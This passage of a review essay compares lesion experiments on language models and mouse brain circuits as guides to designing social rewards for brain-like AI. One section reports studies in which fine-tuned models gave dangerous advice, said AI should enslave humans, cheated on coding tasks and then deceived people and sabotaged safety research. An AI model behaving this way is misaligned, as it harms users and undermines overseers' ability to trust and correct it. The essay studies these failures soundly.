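They then damaged up to 2% of these components. In the model with experts, Wernicke damage lowered the overall test score more than Broca damage did, and the gap grew as the damage increased. In the ordinary model, both kinds of damage led to similarly low scores. A gap in overall scores could simply mean that one kind of damage was more harmful. The scale also doesn't fit language models well, since the intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, just above the 93.8 cutoff below which a person counts as having aphasia.

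*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It describes a search for attention heads, components that carry information between words, whose removal would make a model's answer resemble aphasic speech when it told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. But the sets of heads removed to imitate Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped, typically sharing more than half the heads in the smaller set. When the damaged models answered other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers.

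The search had found sets of heads whose removal happened to produce the right kind of story. Someone who read only the successful stories might mistake these sets for one part that handles grammar and another that handles meaning. A long enough search can find nearly any pattern, as it can when researchers hand-pick patients.

A more informative approach starts with a known difference between people and machines. Unlike people, models that name pictures have no stage that assembles speech sounds. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted that a damaged model and people with aphasia would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures. They did not expect the same overlap for errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

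One study compared a model with 88 patients on 175 pictures. Six of eight kinds of response showed correlations of 0.32 to 0.50, while sound-based word errors and unrecognisable made-up words showed almost none. This picture-by-picture comparison is harder to pass than the one in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), which tests whether a damaged model can match the mix of errors an individual patient makes, because a model could match the mix while failing on completely different pictures.

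The results fit the theory that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages. But several of the correlations could arise without a shared mechanism, because some pictures may be harder for any system to name. Made-up words that sounded like the right answer also correlated, although they seem to involve assembling sounds too.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, matched a damaged model's errors to places in the human brain. They used patients' errors to build a formula that predicts where a stroke has caused damage, and applied it to the model's errors. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted damage resembled the damage in patients with similar errors more closely than expected by chance.

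However, both sides of this comparison depend on the same link between patients' errors and their injuries. If a model makes errors like a patient's, the formula will tend to predict an injury like that patient's, whatever caused the model's errors. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not imply the same mechanism.

### Self-repair

Removing a part of a network can also be misleading because other parts may compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

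In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called the Hydra effect, when they removed whole attention layers from a larger model. Suppose one layer adds 3 points to the score of the correct word and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 4. If the first layer is removed and the later one then adds 3 instead of 1, the total falls only to 3, which makes the first layer's contribution look like 1 point instead of 3.

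Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs in several families of models but is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Some of it comes from the way a model rescales its internal activity to a standard size before it outputs a word, rather than from back-up parts. If one contribution disappears, the rescaling enlarges those that remain.

Birds that lost the brain region Nif took days to recover their song, so tests done immediately after the loss exaggerated the region's importance. A language model compensates for a missing part while computing the next word, without any learning, so even an immediate test can understate what that part did.

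Larger models may be especially hard to impair. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after removing a single layer from a model with seven billion parameters, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once. Self-repair or existing redundancy between layers could explain this. An engineer who deleted a component and saw no change would have to disable the likely back-ups too before concluding that the component did nothing.

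### Social traits that change together

Most of these experiments concern language and reasoning. The most relevant evidence about social dispositions comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

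In another version of the experiment, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model therefore seems to have learned about the kind of character who would secretly harm a user, not just about code.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such traits inside models. They had a model answer the same questions with instructions to show a trait, such as being evil, and with instructions to avoid it. They then subtracted one average pattern of activity from the other:

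persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding this vector to the model's activity strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The paper also found similar vectors for flattery and for making things up. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector predicted how strongly the model would show that trait afterwards. But fine-tuning on examples of one fault often strengthened other traits too, and even fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths problems could strengthen these traits.

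A trait can therefore have its own direction inside a model even though training rarely changes that trait without changing others. Kadlec and van Rooij made the same point about patients with their example of two processes that can't vary independently. The persona vectors are better evidence in one respect, because researchers can move a model along one of them directly and observe the effect.

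Later work suggests that the traits don't have to change together. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in their answers on other subjects. These models gave bad advice only about medicine. Without the penalty, the models became broadly misaligned, apparently because this was an easier way to fit the examples. A team at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse emergent misalignment.

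Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how Byrnes's agents would learn. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but their other bad behaviour became much rarer. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward function alone was not enough to predict the models' dispositions.

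As in Berg and Lulla's experiment, the models may have learned these associations from human writing, in which characters who deceive people often harm them in other ways. A brain-like AGI might have different associations, depending on its experience and rewards.

### Training for separable parts

Designers can also train a network so that its parts are separable from the start. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing. During ordinary training, each example can change any of a network's weights. With gradient routing, the designer decides which weights each kind of example may change:

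change in weight i = −α × mᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is how fast the error grows as weight i increases, and α is the learning rate. The designer sets mᵢ to 1 if the current example may change that weight and to 0 if it may not. The designer can let all examples about one subject change only a particular group of weights, and delete that group after training.

Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world where it could head for two kinds of target, one of which they did not want it to seek. They could label only a small share of the agent's experience, and they used that share to train a separate module for each target. After they removed the module for the unwanted target, the agent mostly went to the other target. The removed module is closer to a removable motive than anything in the aphasia experiments, although the motive was only to reach a particular square.

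In 2025, Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a refined version of an earlier method to confine knowledge of biology to removable weights in a small language model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted these weights, the model needed about seven times as much retraining to recover the knowledge as it did after a standard method for making a trained model forget. Another approach is to train separate experts for the kinds of thinking that different brain networks support. Han and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which this approach preserved reasoning performance and made a model easier to steer.

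The designer still has to say which examples belong to which part. That is fairly easy for articles about biology but harder for concern for others, which could matter in almost any situation that involves people. Success would show that engineers can build a separate part for concern, but not that people have one.

Gradient routing might help engineers follow Byrnes's suggestion of giving an agent spite only during training. They could confine spiteful motives to a removable group of weights while the rest of the network learned to recognise spite from the same experiences. But Cloud and colleagues found that the chosen weights also tend to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled examples. This helps when the aim is to delete everything about biology, but removing the weights that hold spite could also remove the agent's ability to recognise it.

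## Circuit experiments and the removal of reward terms

A stroke or a missing gene usually changes a person permanently, so researchers cannot restore the lost part and check whether the behaviour returns. Neuroscientists can avoid this problem by switching chosen cells on and off in animals that developed normally, and engineers can avoid it by training artificial agents with and without a particular reward term.

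### Loneliness in mice

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for the cells behind loneliness. They kept adult female mice alone, away from the siblings they had lived with, for up to five days, then watched them for ten minutes after reuniting them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sibling. Isolated mice did not explore objects more or seem more anxious, so the change was fairly specific to social behavior.

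Recordings from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, revealed two groups of neurons. "Isolation" neurons were active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when another mouse joined it, and "reunion" neurons did the reverse. The team gave each group a light-sensitive protein so that they could control the neurons with light.

| What the researchers did | Number of mice | Time spent with another mouse |
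|---|---|---|
| Switched isolation neurons on in mice that already had company | 10 | Increased |
| Switched isolation neurons off in lonely mice before a reunion | 8 | Decreased |
| Switched reunion neurons on in lonely mice | 6 | Decreased |
| Switched reunion neurons on in mice that already had company | 7 | No clear change |
| Switched reunion neurons off during a reunion | 8 | No increase |

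The first two rows are better evidence for a social drive than any clinical group provides, because the same cells can increase or decrease social behaviour in animals with a normal history. The result in the last row is unexpected, because silencing reunion neurons should have prolonged contact if they alone satisfied a mouse's need for company. Liu and colleagues suggest that they silenced only some of these neurons, or that something else also satisfies this need.

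Mice avoided a chamber where light switched on their isolation neurons, but these neurons do more than make isolation unpleasant. When the researchers stimulated only the fibres running to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, mice avoided the place but did not eat less or seek more company. Stimulating the fibres to a region that controls appetite made mice eat less, but did not make them avoid the place or seek more company. A designer who copied the drive as a penalty for being alone would copy only the unpleasantness. Unpleasantness alone did not make the mice more sociable, although company may not have relieved it while the light was on.

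The drive also responds to touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider for three days still behaved as if they had been alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced their need for company, but running through a bare tunnel did not. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons that the team recorded. An engineer who copied this drive exactly might build an agent that could satisfy it with soft cloth instead of company.

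In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes cites this research as an example of a circuit separate from those behind his four social rewards. He sees no use for loneliness in making an AI safe. But the experiments measured how much mice sought company, not how kindly they treated their companions, so they do not show whether loneliness and sympathy are separate.

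### Caring for pups and comforting adults

Neurons in the same area also control parenting. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (2014) reports that destroying neurons containing the chemical galanin severely impaired parenting in mice of both sexes, and that activating them made virgin males, which usually attack pups, groom them and attack them less. But destroying these neurons also affected mating in males, and activating them reduced fights between males, so they are not a module for parenting alone.

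Johannes Kohl and colleagues then divided the galanin neurons by where they send signals. *The Neural Circuitry of Parental Behavior*, from Neuroscience News, reports that activating the neurons that connect to a region controlling movement made mice groom pups more. Activating those that connect to the brain's reward system made mice climb over barriers to reach pups but did not change how they treated the pups, and virgin males still attacked them after climbing over.

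A designer who saw only mothers climbing the barrier might call the second group "affection for the young" and build a reward for reaching children. The virgin males show that this could go badly wrong, because wanting to reach someone and wanting to be kind to them can have different causes. This distinction may also be relevant to the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome.

Two drives that look separate can also use some of the same neurons. In March 2026, Fangmiao Sun and colleagues published experiments on mice comforting stressed adult mice. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting adults. When the team silenced neurons that had responded to pups, the mice comforted adults less. A pathway from the medial preoptic area to the reward system could raise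 or lower both behaviours.

Someone designing an AI might leave out parental care because the AI will never have children. If the design copied this circuit, leaving out parental care would probably also make the AI less inclined to comfort adults.

Finer tools might still separate the two, as Kohl's did for grooming pups and wanting to reach them. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* gives another example from the ventromedial hypothalamus, where cells involved in aggression, sex and feeding lie close together. Damage there makes animals overeat, while electrical stimulation makes them attack. Activating only one part of this region with light made mice attack even inanimate objects, and silencing that part reduced attacks on intruders.

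Some neurons suppress parental care. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* describes Mei and colleagues' experiment on female mice that did not normally harm pups. Activating one group of neurons with light made the mice kill pups and neglect their mothering, and they behaved normally again when the light went off. *Parenting*, a review, describes a model in which one pathway promotes parenting and another inhibits it. A cruel animal may therefore have too little activity in the first pathway or too much in the second. The same could be true of a callous person, in which case adding a reward for kindness would not correct the original fault.

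Activating a precisely targeted group of neurons can also activate others. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* reports that when researchers activated one group of hypothalamic neurons in mothers with no pups present, the share of active neurons in a separate group, already known to be involved in parenting, rose from 7.7% to 48.1%. Activating the first group can set off parenting, but other cells may be mostly responsible for the behavior.

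### From mice to people

Researchers can't do these experiments on people, so it is unclear how far the results apply to humans. Parenting is the most promising case. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving and grooming pups without seriously impairing movement or perception, and researchers have found similar effects in mice, sheep and marmosets. Marmosets are primates, so the region probably matters for human parenting too.

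Compassion for adults is a harder case. Mice groom and lick cagemates that are in pain. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour to a signal from the hypothalamus to the central-medial amygdala, which connects to the reward system. According to the commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, silencing the connection from the amygdala to the reward system reduced the care that mice gave.

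If human compassion depended on the same cells, S.M. should have very little of it, because she has lost both amygdalae. People may use a different circuit, or her brain may have compensated as the disease slowly damaged her amygdalae, whereas the mice's brains had no time to adjust before testing.

Activating the connection also lowered a stress hormone in the mice watching a distressed cagemate. A mouse might therefore help because helping calms it down. For a designer, a reward for relieving another's distress is very different from a reward for relieving one's own, because an agent with the second reward could walk away instead of helping.

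Researchers can also read too much into a mouse's behaviour. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* discusses an experiment in which mice touched the mouth and eyes of an anaesthetised partner. The hormone oxytocin makes mice investigate each other, and the commentary suggests that this could be enough to explain the contact. The mice may have been finding out why their partner wasn't moving rather than trying to revive it.

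Liu and colleagues tested six strains of mice, some of which reacted strongly to isolation and others only weakly. The strain with the strongest reaction preferred the cloth tunnel after a day alone, but another strain showed no preference even after longer isolation. If touch matters much more to one strain than to another, its role in human loneliness is hard to predict.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate signal for thinking about another member of one's species, and he suggests a way to test this part of his theory in animals. Researchers could locate cells that detect faces, trace those cells' outputs, and study each destination in turn. He guesses that the signal is in the medial preoptic area. Finding it would support this part of his theory, but researchers would still have to show that it feeds into a circuit for compassion.

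Most of these experiments briefly switch cells on or off in adult animals, so they show much more about what the cells do in adulthood than about how they affected learning when the animal was young. Silencing the same cells throughout an animal's youth would help, but the rest of its brain might then develop differently. These effects on learning are easier to study in artificial agents, because engineers can train thousands of them.

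### Two reward terms that work together

Reward terms are separate in an agent's code, but their effects on its behaviour need not be. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI should probably find it rewarding to pay attention to people, because sympathy can only affect an agent that is thinking about somebody. Suppose engineers train many robots with and without such an attention reward, and with and without a reward for relieving distress. They then measure how often the robots help:

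| | No attention reward | Attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No relief reward** | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Relief reward** | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The relief reward alone adds 0.10 and the attention reward alone adds 0.05. If their effects simply added up, robots with both would help 45% of the time. They actually help 90% of the time, and the difference is the interaction between the terms:

0.90 − 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.45

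Together, the two terms raise helping by 0.60, and three-quarters of that increase belongs to neither term on its own.

The earlier model of helping, logistic(wp − c), produces these numbers almost exactly. With a cost c of 0.89, the attention reward would have to raise the chance of noticing distress, p, from 0.15 to 0.96, and the relief reward would have to raise how much the robot cares, w, from 0.28 to 3.23. Because the model multiplies w by p, raising only one of them increases helping much less than raising both.

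An engineer who only deleted terms from the complete robot would find a drop of 0.55 without the relief reward and 0.50 without the attention reward. These add up to 1.05, although the largest possible drop is 0.60. An engineer who only added one term at a time might conclude that both were nearly useless. To avoid both mistakes, engineers need to compare robots with both rewards, each reward alone, and neither. Clinical researchers can rarely make the equivalent comparison. They might find a person who lacks one drive, but hardly ever another who lacks a second drive and a third who lacks both.

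The full comparison requires training many robots, because robots trained in the same way still differ by chance and engineers have to average over them. An interaction combines four averages, compared with two in a simple comparison, so measuring an interaction with the same precision takes twice as many robots of each kind. Byrnes's four social rewards would need 16 combinations.

Deleting a term also reduces the total reward, which could slow learning in general. A fair comparison would include robots that get an equally large reward for something unrelated to people, such as tidying.

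### Removing a term before, during and after training

Engineers should also vary when they delete the term, because an agent can keep values it learned from a reward that no longer exists. Suppose the attention reward could play one of three roles in making a robot helpful:

| Role of the attention reward | Deleted before training | Deleted halfway | Deleted at the end, followed by more learning |
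|---|---|---|---|
| It starts a habit that other rewards then maintain | Rarely helps | Helps | Helps |
| It has to maintain the habit itself | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |
| Other rewards can do the same job | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Deleting the reward only before training would not distinguish a reward that starts the habit from one that has to maintain it. Deleting it only at the end would separate those two cases, but it could not show whether a reward that isn't needed to maintain the habit was needed to start it. Running both experiments would distinguish all three cases, and deleting the reward at several points during training would show how long the agent needs it.

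The further learning in the last column is essential because many trained agents choose their actions without using the reward function, which only guides learning. If an engineer deletes a reward term after learning has stopped, these agents behave as before, even if the term affected what they learned.

### Social rewards in groups of artificial agents

Engineers have mostly studied social rewards in games where several agents learn at once. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind borrowed the idea of inequity aversion from economics. Each agent received

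reward = own points − α × (others' average lead) − β × (own average lead)

where the leads compare players' recent points. The α term resembles envy, because the agent dislikes having less than others. The β term resembles guilt about having more.

In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no points. Selfish agents did badly, but in groups of five agents with the guilt term, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected far more apples. In another game, Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. A single agent with the envy term could prevent this by fining agents that took too much.

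The guilt term was especially useful where someone had to do unrewarded work, and the envy term helped where agents could punish each other, so neither is a general component for cooperation. An engineer who tested the envy term in only one game could easily misjudge its value.

In 2025, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man studied agents that had to keep their own bodies in a healthy state, for instance by eating. Some could observe their partner's internal state. Others had their state coupled to the partner's, so that the partner's distress made them worse off too. Agents helped their partners only when their states were coupled. Those that could only observe their partner's need were much like people with psychopathy, who may understand a victim's feelings without caring about them. The result isn't surprising, since an agent that gains nothing from its partner's health has no reason to give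 food away, but it confirms that an engineer can supply knowledge of another's need separately from the motive to help.

In work presented in 2025, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They changed the reward partway through training. One moral reward penalized the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and another counted both players' points. Training with a moral reward could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some moral strategies carried over to other games. So, at least in simple games, a designer can change an agent's behavior by adding a social reward late.

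Agents can also learn to cooperate without any social reward. In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues trained agents to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, rewarding each agent only for its own points. Agents that practised with a varied mix of partners learned to adapt to whoever they were playing. This gave each agent a reason to influence the other's behaviour, and they ended up cooperating. Deleting a social reward from agents trained with such partners might therefore make little difference, even if the same reward was essential in a less varied group. Engineers who want to know what a reward term does have to repeat the deletion test with different partners.

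### Testing whether an agent needs spite

The same methods could help answer Byrnes's question about whether an AI can do without spite. His simplest proposal is to fix f, the setting for friend or enemy, at a positive value, but this would replace spite with sympathy. With the numbers used earlier, an enemy's distress gives a spiteful agent a reward of 6, whereas an agent with f fixed at 1 would get −6. If engineers compared only these two agents, they could not tell whether a difference came from losing spite or from gaining sympathy. They would also need to test agents that are indifferent to their enemies and so get 0.

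The three agents would treat bullies differently. Suppose an agent can fine a bully 50 points, and that this saves each of four victims some points. If all the agents sympathise fully with the victims, and the feelings involved are proportional to points, fining the bully is worth the following:

| Saved per victim | Spiteful agent | Indifferent agent | Agent that sympathises with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
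| 20 points | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 10 points | 90 | 40 | −10 |

Byrnes is right that an agent without spite can still oppose a bully, since all three agents would impose the fine in the first case. In the second case, the agent that sympathises with everyone would let the bully carry on. That may be the better choice if the fine does more harm than good. But a bully who learns that nobody will punish him may bully more, so the test should use bullies that learn. A good planner might foresee this and impose the fine, which would support Byrnes's view that planning can replace spite.

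Byrnes's other worry is that an agent that has never felt spite might fail to recognise it. To test this, engineers could train some agents with spite throughout, some with a very low level of it, some with it only for the first half of training, and some without it. They could then show each agent how others behave and ask it to predict who will try to hurt whom. The agents would have to read others' feelings as Byrnes thinks people do, using predictors trained on their own feelings. An ordinary agent could learn to recognise spite just by watching spiteful agents, so its success would not show that his worry is mistaken.

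It would, however, suggest a way around the problem, and Byrnes tentatively prefers something similar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AI that learns about emotions by watching people, for example on YouTube. Programmers would then find and label its concepts of those emotions, so it might never have to feel spite itself. He notes, though, that labels that keep updating may stop matching what the programmers meant as the world changes, while fixed labels may go out of date as the AI learns new things.

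If agents could recognise spite later only if they had felt it early in training, designers would have a reason to reward it at first and then remove the reward. They would also have to make sure that the learned motive faded after the reward was gone. To do this, they would need to give the agent repeated chances to hurt an enemy, in a simulation where no one could come to harm, until it stopped taking them.
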